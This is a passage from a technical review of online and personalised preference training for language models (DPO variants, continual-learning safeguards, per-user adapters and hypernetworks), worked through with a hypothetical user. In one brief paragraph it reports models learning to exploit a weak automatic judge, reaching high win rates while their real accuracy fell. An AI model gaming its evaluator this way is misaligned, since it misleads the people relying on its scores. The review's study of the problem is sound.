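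The benefits are small. After three large batches, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% for iterated DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, XPO scored 27.2% and iterated DPO 24.9%. XPO also avoided most of a drop in school-level maths performance. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the win rates by 3 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues later compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three seeds each, and XPO scored 59.1% on AlpacaEval 2 against 59.0% for plain online DPO.

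A user like Ana can explore with less effort by editing. If she rewrites a chatty email as a formal one, the resulting pair includes a response that the model might not have produced in years of sampling. The pair is not on-policy, because Ana wrote the better response, so a personal assistant should not be trained only on its own drafts.

### What labels cost one person

Guo and colleagues saw the model's behaviour change after about 2,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, or 256,000 comparisons. At ten comparisons a day, Ana would need 70 years to provide that many. Guo and colleagues conclude that fitting a model to one person in this way requires fundamental advances. They used a very low learning rate. An adapter trained at a higher rate would change sooner, but a single mistaken click would do more damage.

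Active preference learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed by asking only about informative pairs. It selects the prompts on which the model's responses vary most, and then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared this method with choosing pairs at random and found no consistent gain in win rate on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that two samples from a capable model usually differ enough to be informative anyway. Active selection also made each cycle of questions and updates about 20 times slower, but it did protect the weakest model, Gemma-2B, against occasional runs in which its general abilities collapsed.

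Another way is to have a model do most of the scoring in place of an expert. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment experiments and also graded them. The grader learned from an expert's written comments, with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, playing the expert. A written comment carries more information than a choice between two drafts, and Ana already writes some when she complains.

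### Asking only about unresolved trade-offs

Zhang and colleagues' method, MPG-DPO, uses a person's earlier choices to decide what to ask next. For each prompt, it samples eight drafts and predicts how they would score on qualities such as correctness and conciseness. The predictions are based on an inexpensive evaluator model's scores for earlier drafts.

In a simplified example, Ana has made two choices between book descriptions, with accuracy and clarity each scored from 0 to 1. In the first, she accepted a loss of 0.1 in clarity for a gain of 0.3 in accuracy, which gives the preference direction (0.3, −0.1). In the second, she accepted a loss of 0.1 in accuracy for a gain of 0.4 in clarity, which gives (−0.1, 0.4). The preference cone is the wedge-shaped region made up of all sums of non-negative multiples of these directions. If draft A's scores minus draft B's fall inside the cone,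 her past choices imply that she would prefer A.

The same test can be put in terms of weights. If Ana gives accuracy a weight of w and clarity a weight of 1 − w, her choice of the more accurate description requires 0.3w − 0.1(1 − w) ≥ 0, so w is at least 0.25. Her choice of the clearer one requires w to be at most 0.8. A draft that scores higher than another at both limits also does so at every weight in between, and therefore dominates it. Suppose the assistant has written four new drafts:

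| Draft | Accuracy | Clarity | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.740 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.563 | 0.590 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.560 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.680 |

Draft B is slightly clearer than A but scores lower at both limits on w, so the system drops B without asking Ana. Among the pairs whose order reverses between the two limits, it then looks for the one with the largest margin, where the margin is the smaller of the two leads. C beats A by 0.15 at one limit and loses by 0.18 at the other, so their margin is 0.15. The margin is 0.10 for C and D and 0.05 for A and D, so the system shows Ana A and C. If she picks A, she has accepted a loss of 0.3 in clarity for an equal gain in accuracy, and the lower limit on w rises to 0.5. The system then trains the policy with an ordinary DPO step on A over C.

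The full method has five qualities and allows for errors in the predicted scores, dropping a draft only when it is confident that another one dominates it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds out of T in which Ana sees a dominated draft is at most

(12a²κp/Δ²) × log(1 + 2T/(λp))

where p is the number of features that describe a draft, λ is a constant of the regression that predicts the scores, and a reflects the uncertainty of those predictions. The bound grows only as (log T)², so the share of wasted questions tends to zero. The proof assumes that scores depend linearly on the features, apart from noise. It also assumes that some undominated draft beats each dominated one by at least Δ under every rule in the cone, and that the pairs shown reveal enough about that better draft, to a degree set by κ.

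This guarantee is of little use for one person. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, κ = 1, and Δ at its maximum of 1, the bound for 52 comparisons is at least 56, which is more than the number of questions. The guarantee also covers only dominance under the learned cone, not whether the cone matches Ana's preferences or whether the model's drafts improve.

In the experiments, the language model Kimi-K3 made all the choices, and the evaluator Prometheus 2 scored the five qualities. With equal numbers of comparisons, MPG-DPO beat online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points across three 7-billion-parameter models. Both parts of the selection seem necessary. On the Qwen model, the full method reached 60.7%, but removing either the filter or the search for trade-offs lowered this to about 59%, the level of plain online DPO.

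Zhang and colleagues tested personalisation by having three other language models, rather than people, take turns as the "user". Each one both supplied the labels and judged the results. MPG-DPO had the highest average score in every case, although its lead over XPO with the DeepSeek judge was only 0.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. The method also started with earlier choices from the judge, and learned more slowly without them.

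### Judges with one stable standard

The same objection applies to nearly all the evidence for online training. In each of these experiments, a program, a reward model or a language model supplied the labels and applied the same standard throughout. Human raters assessed Guo and colleagues' finished models but did not label the data for their online training.

A model can also learn to exploit a fixed automatic judge. Oh and colleagues trained models against a weak judge and reached win rates above 90%, while accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points in some runs. Stronger judges reduced the problem. These results weaken the claim that the loop corrects its own errors, since it can only correct errors the judge detects. Ana would notice if her assistant started writing nonsense emails, but not if it became worse at maths, which she never asks it to do.

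Supporters can reply that an automatic judge need not represent the average person. Guo and colleagues told theirs to prefer "helpful and very short" responses, and the trained model's answers shrank from about 120 tokens to 40. Human raters gave the shorter answers 3.26 out of 5, down from 4.08 without the instruction but still above the starting model's 3.19. A developer could put Ana's preferences into the judge's instructions in the same way and obtain thousands of labels without asking her anything. The training would be only as good as that description, so if nobody revised it in July, the judge would keep rewarding chatty emails to libraries.

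Changing preferences are a problem even when Ana supplies every label herself. In the version of online DPO that Xie and colleagues analyse, each new pair joins all the earlier ones, and every pair counts equally. By the end of August, the data would contain 26 pairs from the first half of the year and about nine from the second. This is sensible if the judge never changes, because old labels stay correct. MPG-DPO gives old choices even more influence. Suppose that, after choosing A over C, Ana starts to accept a loss of 0.3 in accuracy for a gain of only 0.1 in clarity. Her earlier choices put w between 0.5 and 0.8, and the more accurate draft scores higher at every weight in that range, so the system treats the new choice as noise and leaves it out of the cone. DPO still trains on the pair, but the filter keeps removing the kind of draft she now prefers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that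 they studied only changes in the model's responses, not changes in what people value. Fresh responses keep the data up to date with the model, but keeping it up to date with Ana's preferences also requires a rule for when her old choices should stop counting, or a method such as Fast-Slow Chasing DPO that learns at two speeds.

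## The case for treating old preferences differently from new ones

Ordinary DPO gives each of Ana's 26 comparisons from the first half of the year the same weight as each of the nine or so from July and August. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), DPO and RLHF both assume that preferences remain stable, so a real change of mind looks like a labelling error.

Some researchers think training should depend on when the user made each choice. A user's old choices of chatty emails should then count for less, but later training should not erase her dislike of exclamation marks. Most methods proposed so far either give old preferences less weight or protect them from being overwritten.

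### Letting old comparisons fade

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward in the Bradley–Terry model change over time and fit the policy to its present value. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each comparison's loss by a discount that depends on its age:

Non-stationary DPO: L = −(sum over all pairs of γᵃ × log σ(β[ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)]))

Here a is the comparison's age in time steps, with the newest at zero, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The discount multiplies the update from each pair by γ^a. With γ = 0.95, a comparison that is 20 steps old has a weight of 0.36, and one that is 50 steps old has a weight of 0.08. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

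If one step is a week, a discount of 0.95 reduces the share of Ana's 26 older comparisons from 74% of the total weight to 56%. A discount of 0.9 reduces it to 37%, but all her comparisons together can then never weigh more than ten new ones.

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalisation. Let n be the number of comparisons, T the number of time steps and B an upper limit on the total distance that the best policy's parameters travel over the period. With γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows no faster than

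d × √B / n^(1/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, against four times as many for standard methods when preferences are stable. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n, so it promises nothing for a user who drifts at a steady rate. It also requires data from every time step and a known B, which nobody could supply for Ana.

The method is less sensitive to γ than the formula suggests. In a toy problem with eight parameters, Son and colleagues rotated the true preferences during the middle third of 100 time steps. The formula gives a γ of about 0.94 for this problem, but accuracy stayed above 80% for values from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window, which drops every comparison older than a cutoff, did about as well when its length was right but worse when it was too long.

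The language-model experiments used LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B and measured how often the policy ranked new pairs correctly. In one experiment, two reward models with different standards labelled 10,000 pairs, one before a change point and the other after it. When the change came late and affected most of the labels, non-stationary DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points. In another, the labels shifted gradually from the survey answers of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO exceeded 60% accuracy, while ordinary DPO reached about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt instead of discounting made little difference.

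Non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO when preferences had not changed. This is reassuring for a developer with plenty of data, since the experiment had about 100 comparisons per time step. But Ana makes only one comparison a week, and with γ = 0.95 her 52 comparisons from a year would together count for less than 19 new ones. If her tastes had stayed the same, the discount would have wasted most of her evidence.

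Two features of the experiments also favoured the method. In a test on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues set γ from the known date of the change, which an assistant would not have. This gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. They also assigned these comparisons, and those from the two reward models, to time steps at random, so the kinds of prompt that appeared before a change also appeared after it. Ana, by contrast, may have corrected an exclamation mark in February and never needed to again. By the end of August that correction has about a quarter of its original weight, although she still means it.

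### When only some preferences change

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue that usually only some of a user's preferences drift. A user who moves from concise answers to detailed ones still wants accurate facts, so a system that discounts all old preferences equally has to relearn the ones that never changed.

Their system leaves the language models frozen and learns which of several available responses a user will rate highly. A small network turns the user and the response into a feature vector g and predicts a rating. The system also tracks its uncertainty in each direction of the feature space and explores uncertain directions more. Normally this uncertainty only shrinks as ratings accumulate. If a rating differs from the prediction by more than the user's recent average error, however, PEARL adds

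η × (error)² × ggᵀ

to the uncertainty matrix, where η is a constant. Suppose the system predicts a rating of 0.2 for a formal email and Ana gives it 0.9. The error of 0.7 adds 49 times as much uncertainty as an error of 0.1, and only in the direction of that email's features. What the system knows about exclamation marks survives, provided that the network represents punctuation and formality separately.

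On a benchmark with 1,500 users and 21 language models, PEARL beat sliding windows and uniform discounts by 3 to 10 percentage points under simulated drift. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating. This is good evidence against uniform forgetting, but it comes from a small network that chooses between finished responses. DPO keeps no comparable record of which preferences the policy's weights encode with confidence.

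### General ways to protect earlier learning

Researchers had developed three kinds of protection against forgetting before anyone applied them to preferences.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to important weights:

EWC: L = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × (sum over all weights i of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²)

L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's predictions on the old data depend on that weight. In practice it is the average squared gradient of the log-probability. Moving a weight with F = 10 a given distance from θᵢ* incurs a penalty 100 times as large as moving one with F = 0.1 the same distance.

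Replay mixes stored examples into the new training data, so old preferences still contribute gradients. It needs storage, and a small buffer repeats the same few pairs, which risks the displacement that Pipano and colleagues measured.

O-LoRA, a method from 2023, trains a new adapter for each stage, freezes the earlier ones and penalises overlap between them. The rows of A in the LoRA product BA determine which input directions the adapter responds to. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of A_old × A_newᵀ. When the penalty is zero, the new adapter does not respond to any direction that an old one responds to. A matrix with 4096 columns has room for 512 such adapters of rank 8.

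All three methods treat the old behaviour as correct. If a model's chattiness depends on certain weights in June, EWC makes those weights the hardest to change in July.

### COPR: past targets as constraints

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, apply protection to preferences by giving each comparison a fixed target and storing it. At stage t, the best policy is the previous stage's policy π(t−1) multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, as in the derivation of DPO. COPR calculates this only for the responses that the user has ranked, so the unknown Z(x) cancels:

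P*(y) = π(t−1)(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / (sum of the same product over the ranked responses)

The rewards come from the ranking. In a pair, the chosen response gets a reward of +s and the rejected one gets −s, where s is a random number between 0 and 1 with an average of 1/3. If both of Ana's drafts were equally likely before, with s = 1/3 and β = 1 the target is 66% for the one she chose and 34% for the other. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's shares and those of the targets, so it stops changing the policy once the shares match the targets, as IPO does.

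In later stages, COPR requires the policy to fit a stored sample of old targets at least as well as it did when the stage began. The penalty for each earlier stage rises when the fit to that stage gets worse and falls when it improves.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. COPR's average final score was 0.778, against 0.758 for DPO with replay of 5% of the old data and 0.786 for retraining on all the data with RLHF. Removing COPR's constraints lowered its score to 0.712, and replacing them with ordinary replay raised it to 0.752. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping old examples, and the rest from how COPR uses them. EWC, applied to a model that imitated the preferred responses, lost less on the old tasks than COPR did (0.013 against 0.019), but its final score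 was only 0.736, so it may have forgotten less because it had learned less.

Fixed targets also kept COPR's output varied. DPO with replay continued to widen the gap between the stored chosen and rejected responses, and its texts scored 0.192 on a measure of repetition, compared with 0.097 for COPR and 0.102 for human writing.

An earlier version, *COPR* (2024), varied the amount of stored data and scored 0.764 when storing 1% and 0.784 when storing 10%. Even 1% meant hundreds of examples, because the question-answering task alone had 35,200 training examples. For Ana, 1% would be about one comparison every two years.

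### Fast and slow adapters

Qi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online DPO*, trained two LoRA adapters on the same stream of comparisons, one with a higher learning rate than the other. In their method, OFS-DPO, the two adapters have different losses:

Fast adapter: L_DPO(fast) + α × L_chase

Slow adapter: L_DPO(slow) − α × L_chase

L_chase is the DPO loss with the fast adapter as the policy and the slow adapter as the reference. It pushes the fast adapter to separate chosen from rejected responses more strongly than the slow one does, and pushes the slow one to catch up. At regular intervals, the adapters swap roles if the slow one has the lower DPO loss.

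OFS-DPO uses a fast and a slow adapter to keep updates from dying away as the model learns. The slow adapter does not preserve old preferences, because it trains on the same data as the fast one and can become the fast one at the next swap. The method also keeps up pressure on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which IPO was designed to prevent. In tests with small models, GPT-4 preferred OFS-DPO's outputs to the reference texts 56.8% of the time for film reviews, against 48.8% for DPO. The gains were smaller for summaries (22.3% against 19.4%) and dialogue (23.1% against 19.2%).

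COFS-DPO, the extension to several domains, does store old learning. It trains a separate adapter for each domain, keeps some examples from each, and then searches for the weighted sum of the adapters that performs best on those examples. Qi and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other subjects. With Llama 3 8B, its score on relationship posts rose from 5.87 after the first stage to 7.29 at the end, and it scored 7.09 on the other subjects. Plain DPO went from 5.81 to 5.82 on relationship posts and scored 5.47 on the other subjects.

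DPO's score on the first domain did not fall, so COFS-DPO had no forgetting to prevent in this test. COFS-DPO did better because it combined what the two domains had in common. On the smaller GPT-2, 500 stored examples worked as well as 2,000, but Ana, who makes one comparison a week, would take about ten years to produce even 500.

### LifeAlign: focused replay and filtered updates

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, changed both the loss and the way each update enters the model. Their focalised loss reduces the pressure on pairs that the model already ranks well:

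L = −[1 − σ(m)]² × log σ(m)

where m is the DPO margin. At a margin of 3, the gradient weight is 0.0003, compared with 0.047 in DPO. At −3 it is 1.13, compared with 0.95. Replayed pairs therefore have almost no effect until the model starts to get them wrong. The replay buffer has a fixed size and drops the oldest examples when it is full.

After each stage, LifeAlign filters the change in the adapter before making it permanent. It first breaks the change into components and discards the weakest, keeping 90% of the total squared size. It then splits the remainder into a part along the directions of earlier updates, which it adds to the model at half strength, and a part at right angles to them, which it adds at full strength. If an earlier update pointed along (1, 0) and the new one is (−0.6, 0.8), the model receives (−0.3, 0.8). LifeAlign halves the −0.6 whether it is accidental damage to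 an old preference or the reversal that Ana wanted.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six datasets in turn, covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The scores in the table below are averages of two measures of word overlap and a language model's grades, all on a scale of 0 to 100. The middle column shows how much scores on earlier tasks changed, on average, between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole sequence.

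| Method | Change on earlier tasks | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence, no protection | −13.4 | 22.3 |
| O-LoRA | −10.5 | 23.5 |
| EWC | −8.8 | 26.1 |
| Replay | −4.5 | 32.2 |
| LifeAlign | +0.9 | 37.7 |
| All tasks trained together | – | 38.0 |

Replay, the simplest remedy, did better than EWC and O-LoRA. Most of LifeAlign's further gain came from the filter. On the language model's grades, the filter alone reduced the average drop on earlier tasks from 7.0 points to almost zero, while the focalised loss alone reduced it to 4.5. Earlier tasks were less well protected on Mistral-7B, where their grades fell by 1.7 points.

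### Which model should be the reference

A system that trains in stages can keep the original model as the reference throughout, which anchors the policy to its behaviour before personalisation, or switch to the previous stage's model, which anchors it to its latest behaviour. Son and colleagues keep the original, as do Qi and colleagues. COPR builds its targets from the previous stage's model, and *φ-DPO* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses that model as the DPO reference when training models that handle images and text.

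The choice changes the next update. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, by the end of June, training has raised a chatty email's log-ratio against the original model to 20 above a formal email's.

| Ana's choice in July | Gradient weight, original model as reference | Gradient weight, June model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty over formal again | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Formal over chatty | 0.88 | 0.50 |

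Measured against the original model, her usual choice has a margin of +2 and barely changes the weights, while the reversal has a margin of −2 and changes them a great deal. Measured against the June model, both margins start at zero, so the two choices affect the weights equally. When the reversed pair reaches a margin of 1 against the original model, the formal email's log-ratio is 10 higher than the chatty email's. When it reaches the same margin against the June model, the chatty email's log-ratio relative to the original model is still 10 higher. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the assistant may go on writing chatty emails.

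As in iterated DPO, the rewards add up when the reference moves, so after T months the optimal policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β)

where r₁ to r_T are the monthly rewards for the response. Six months of preferring chatty emails would take six equally strong months of the opposite preference to cancel, which means the end of December for Ana. With the original model as a fixed reference, the optimum depends only on the rewards in the current training data. It adapts faster, but a month with no evidence about exclamation marks pulls that habit back towards the original model's. Non-stationary DPO avoids this by keeping old comparisons in the data at a lower weight.

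Truong and colleagues use β to balance stability against plasticity, but they prove that the KL divergence between the current model and the one from the previous stage is at least (log 2 − L)²/C, where L is the DPO loss and C is a constant. Before training, L equals log 2 and the divergence can be zero. Lowering the loss then forces the policy away from its predecessor, so adjusting β can limit this movement but not prevent it.

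Margins from different training stages are comparable only if they are computed against the same reference model. Bhandari and colleagues reset the reference during training but evaluated every stage against the original model. By that measure, later training weakened earlier preferences but did not erase them.

### Stale or merely forgotten

Fading old preferences and protecting them have opposite effects on any old pair that the updated model ranks in the reverse of the recorded order. Suppose the buffer still holds a January pair in which Ana chose a chatty email over a formal one. By September the assistant has learned to write formally, so it ranks the formal email higher. LifeAlign's focalised loss then gives the pair a high weight, and COPR raises its penalty, because both methods treat the error as forgetting. Each would push the assistant back towards the chatty emails Ana no longer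 wants. Non-stationary DPO would let the pair fade, along with the February correction about exclamation marks.

A method that did both jobs would have to identify the old choices that Ana still stands by. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes continual alignment as a problem of deciding which values to preserve, update or activate only in certain contexts, as well as a problem of retention. Context matters for Ana, whose chatty style may suit the newsletter but not library emails. An assistant could settle some cases by showing her an old pair again, but each question would use up one of her few comparisons.

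The benchmarks rarely expose this problem. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both count a lower score on any earlier task as forgetting, so a model that rightly stopped writing chatty emails would be penalised. Their tasks also have clear boundaries, and most do not contradict one another. For example, learning to summarise Reddit posts does not make earlier answers to questions wrong. Ana's change has no clear boundary, because she may want formal emails for one library in July and for all of them by October, with some inconsistent choices in between.

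Son and colleagues' experiments with gradual change come closest to this. In one, the labels shifted from a helpfulness score to a safety score during a third of the period, and non-stationary DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 percentage points. But the labels came from reward models that changed steadily in one direction, and each time step had about 150 comparisons.

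## The case for giving each user their own small set of weights

Fading or protecting old preferences addresses conflicts between Ana's old and new preferences. If a system trains one model on everybody's feedback, her preferences also conflict with other people's. Suppose many users compare the same chatty and formal drafts, and a share s of them choose the chatty one. The average DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = s, where m is the margin in favour of the chatty draft, which gives m = log(s/(1 − s)). If users split evenly, this margin is zero and their feedback doesn't move the model towards either style. If 80% choose the chatty draft, the margin is 1.4, and Ana gets chatty emails whatever she chooses. Giving Ana her own weights avoids this because only her choices enter the loss used to train them.

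Separate weights also let the shared model stay frozen, so a bad update for Ana cannot affect anyone else, and switching her weights off restores the original model. Her weights may capture habits that are hard to describe. Ana could tell an assistant that she likes short copy, but she probably couldn't explain how she gets from a book's plot to her verdict on it. She could also keep her weights on her own laptop, or delete them.

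The four designs below keep these advantages to different degrees. They also differ in how many weights the system trains for Ana alone, from about four million to none.

### OPPU: one adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, proposed the simplest design, One PEFT Per User (OPPU), named after the family of methods that includes LoRA. They first trained a shared Llama-2-7B model on each task using other people's data, then froze it and trained one LoRA adapter on each user's history. The adapters learned by imitation, for example by reproducing the titles a researcher had given earlier papers. Kim and Kim's selective method also gives each user an adapter, but trains it on only part of the user's history.

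Tan, Zeng and colleagues tested per-user adapters on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks, using the 100 users with the longest histories in each task. The adapters raised accuracy in predicting a user's film tags from 47.8% to 60.0%, and the ROUGE-1 score for generating paper titles from 0.476 to 0.519.

One of their experiments is relevant to habits that are hard to describe. They cut each user's history down to the 100 items least similar to the current request. When the task was to write paper titles, retrieving one of these items gave a ROUGE-1 score of 0.475, no better than the model without personalisation, while an adapter trained on the items scored 0.493. The adapters had apparently learned something general about how each researcher writes titles. But when the task was to rewrite tweets in the user's style, the adapter scored 0.528, compared with 0.527 without personalisation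 and 0.543 with one retrieved tweet. This weakens the argument about style, because style matters more in tweets than in paper titles.

### TAP-PER: a learned prefix

*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from COPE's, replaces the adapter with a prefix of eight vectors placed before the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a user's prefix has 32,768, compared with about 4.2 million in an OPPU adapter for the same model. Training adjusts the vectors to make the user's past outputs more likely, and they do not correspond to words.

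Their system, TAP-PER, adds this prefix to a second one, which it computes afresh for each request from the user's history. A shared network scores every past record for relevance and lowers the score with age:

adjusted score = relevance − λ₁ log(1 + time gap) − λ₂ log(1 + position gap)

The position gap measures how far back the record is in the history, and the system learns both constants. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the records' vectors. It then turns that average into the second prefix. If λ₁ were 0.5 and time were measured in days, an email from last week would get about 4.8 times the weight of an equally relevant one from 180 days ago, before the position penalty. Ana's own prefix has no such discount, so in principle it could encode her dislike of exclamation marks while the second prefix reflects her recent emails.

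TAP-PER beat OPPU on all six LaMP tasks tested. It tagged films with 75.1% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the best version of OPPU. Removing the user's own prefix lowered TAP-PER's accuracy to 65.7%, and removing the age penalties lowered it to 71.4%. But TAP-PER also trains about 205 million shared weights that OPPU does not have. The comparison therefore shows that a user needs few private weights when a large shared network has learned to use them, but it does not show that a prefix is better than an adapter.

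The system can update a user's prefix without changing anything else. Cao, Zhang and colleagues trained TAP-PER on the first half of each user's history, then added the rest in five batches. Updating only the prefix brought steady gains on paper titles, where histories averaged 443 records, but smaller gains on film tags, where they averaged 56. Updating the shared parts as well came within about one point of retraining from scratch on both tasks. This worked better than updating the prefix alone for users with short histories, but it gave up the separation between users.

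### COPE: embeddings trained with a shared model

COPE's embeddings are also prefixes. Each user has ten vectors, or about 20,000 numbers for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Unlike the other three designs, COPE learns from feedback on the model's own responses. Each update combines three objectives.

1. Preference capture uses the comments that some users leave. It adjusts a user's embedding so that the model, given the request and its own response, would assign the actual comment a higher probability. The shared weights stay fixed in this step, so the information in "too chatty for a library" has to go into Ana's embedding.
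2. Self-evaluation trains the model to guess the user's comment and then predict the score, from 0 to 3. The reward is 1 − |error|/3, plus 1 for an exact match, so a correct prediction earns 2 and one that is off by a point earns 0.67. A quarter of the time, the model sees the real comment before predicting. This step changes both the embedding and the shared weights.
3. Response optimisation rewards a response with the user's score, or with the model's predicted score if the user gave none. A separate model checks whether the response completes the task, and the reward is zero if it does not. This step changes only the shared weights, with a penalty for departing from the original model.

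The predicted scores let COPE learn from interactions that drew no feedback, but they are rough. Cao and colleagues generated two responses to each of many requests and found 423 pairs to which the simulated user gave different scores. The predictions ranked 207 of these pairs correctly and 78 incorrectly, and gave equal scores in the other 138. The predictions were still useful. With feedback on half of all interactions, response optimisation alone scored 3.36 out of 10 in the main test. Adding self-evaluation raised this to 4.57, and adding preference capture raised it to 4.69.

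The simulated users in that test came from PersonaLens, a benchmark that covers 20 domains, such as shopping. Each of the 256 users had three tasks in each of 17 domains, which gave 51 updates per user. Cao and colleagues then tested the system on a fourth task in every domain. The score is a mark out of 10 for fit with the user's preferences, multiplied by 1 if the response was complete and by 0 if it was not. With feedback on 25% of interactions, the average scores were as follows.

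| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.36 |
| Sparse retrieval (matches words in past interactions) | 3.08 |
| Written user profile in the prompt | 3.57 |
| Written profile, with the shared model trained as in COPE | 4.45 |
| COPE | 4.58 |
| Trained model with written profile and sparse retrieval | 4.76 |
| COPE with sparse retrieval | 5.08 |

Training the shared model accounts for most of COPE's lead over the profile. That training raised the score by 0.88 with a written profile in the prompt, and replacing the profile with a learned embedding added only 0.13. The embedding's advantage grew to 0.32 when both systems also used retrieval. A human annotator saw a larger difference. With feedback set at 50%, the annotator preferred COPE's response in 120 of 204 comparisons and the trained profile system's in 36. The annotator judged from a description of each user, so this test also did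 not measure anyone's own preferences.

Because COPE changes the shared weights, one user's feedback can alter the responses another user gets. Cao and colleagues found no sign of damage to general abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 60.1% to 59.9% after all the updates. But MMLU does not measure how much users influence one another, which is the problem separate weights are meant to solve.

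### WASP: adapters written by another network

WASP generates a LoRA adapter for Ana from her interactions in one pass, without doing any training for her. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. Xie and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on other people's histories, so that the adapter generated from a person's texts so far would make that person's next texts more likely.

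WASP represents Ana by a fixed number of vectors, one for each row of A and each column of B in her adapter. With a rank of 8 and two adapted matrices per layer, that makes 32 vectors per layer, however long her history becomes. At each update, the hypernetwork first mixes her previous state with the generic state that every user starts from:

starting state = (1 − Λ) × generic state + Λ × previous state

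The gate Λ, which WASP learns in training, sets how much of each vector to carry over. A value of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of the old vector at this step. Attention then adds information from the new interactions, and the hypernetwork converts the vectors into the new adapter. WASP saves the vectors for the next update, so it does not need the old interactions again.

WASP updates only when the current adapter has begun to fail. For each new batch, it measures how well the personalised model predicts the text Ana actually wrote, subtracts the loss of the unpersonalised model, and normalises the result to get a surprise value u(t). It keeps a running total,

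S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + u(t))

and updates when the total reaches a threshold, normally 0.25. Suppose four weekly batches have surprise values of 0.10, −0.20, 0.15 and 0.12. The total goes from 0.10 to 0, then to 0.15 and 0.27, so the fourth week triggers an update on all the interactions still waiting, and the total returns to zero. A mildly unusual week has no lasting effect if the next one is normal, but a run of formal emails adds up.

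Xie and colleagues compared WASP with a static version that reads only a user's first batch, which holds at most eight texts.

| ROUGE-1 | Amazon reviews | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.279 | 0.399 |
| OPPU, retrained on the whole history at each update | 0.326 | 0.392 |
| WASP, first batch only | 0.329 | 0.401 |
| WASP, with updates | 0.336 | 0.405 |

Updating helped on all eight measures, and its advantage, though small, generally widened as histories grew. For reviews, the first batch alone provides 89% of the total gain over the unpersonalised model.

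The updates mattered far more when preferences reversed. In the film-genre test, which uses synthetic likes and dislikes, WASP was right about all the reversed preferences and 99.7% of those that the later ratings did not mention. OPPU, retrained on old and new ratings together, scored 51.4% and 64.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. Separate weights alone therefore do not resolve a conflict between a user's old and new preferences. WASP's near-perfect score is also partly due to its hypernetwork having trained on 96,000 similar episodes with explicit ratings, whereas Ana does not give emails explicit ratings such as "formal: like".

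### The test with another user's history

An adapter can raise scores without being personal, for instance by making the model write more like the average reviewer. To check for this, Xie and colleagues tested each method with the user's own history, another user's history and no personalisation, and counted how often the user's own history did at least as well as both alternatives. This happened in 58.0% of cases for static WASP and 57.7% for SHINE, another hypernetwork, compared with 49.1% for putting the full history in the prompt and 44.4% for retrieval. On ROUGE-1 alone, WASP's rate was 40.7%, not far above the one third expected if the three outputs were ranked at random.

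P2P, an earlier hypernetwork introduced in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), did worst, at 44.2%. In its original tests, it had slightly outperformed OPPU on average and prepared adapters 33 times faster. Xie and colleagues found that P2P's adapters for different users had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means that two adapters point in the same direction. Two adapters of equal size with that similarity differ by only about 6% of their size. P2P's gains may therefore come mostly from what users have in common. The similarity between WASP's adapters was 0.572, within the range of 0.4 to 0.7 that Tan, Zeng and colleagues found for OPPU. Low similarity alone would prove little, because random adapters would have it too, but together with the results for other users' histories it suggests that WASP learns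 about individuals.

### Too little data from one person

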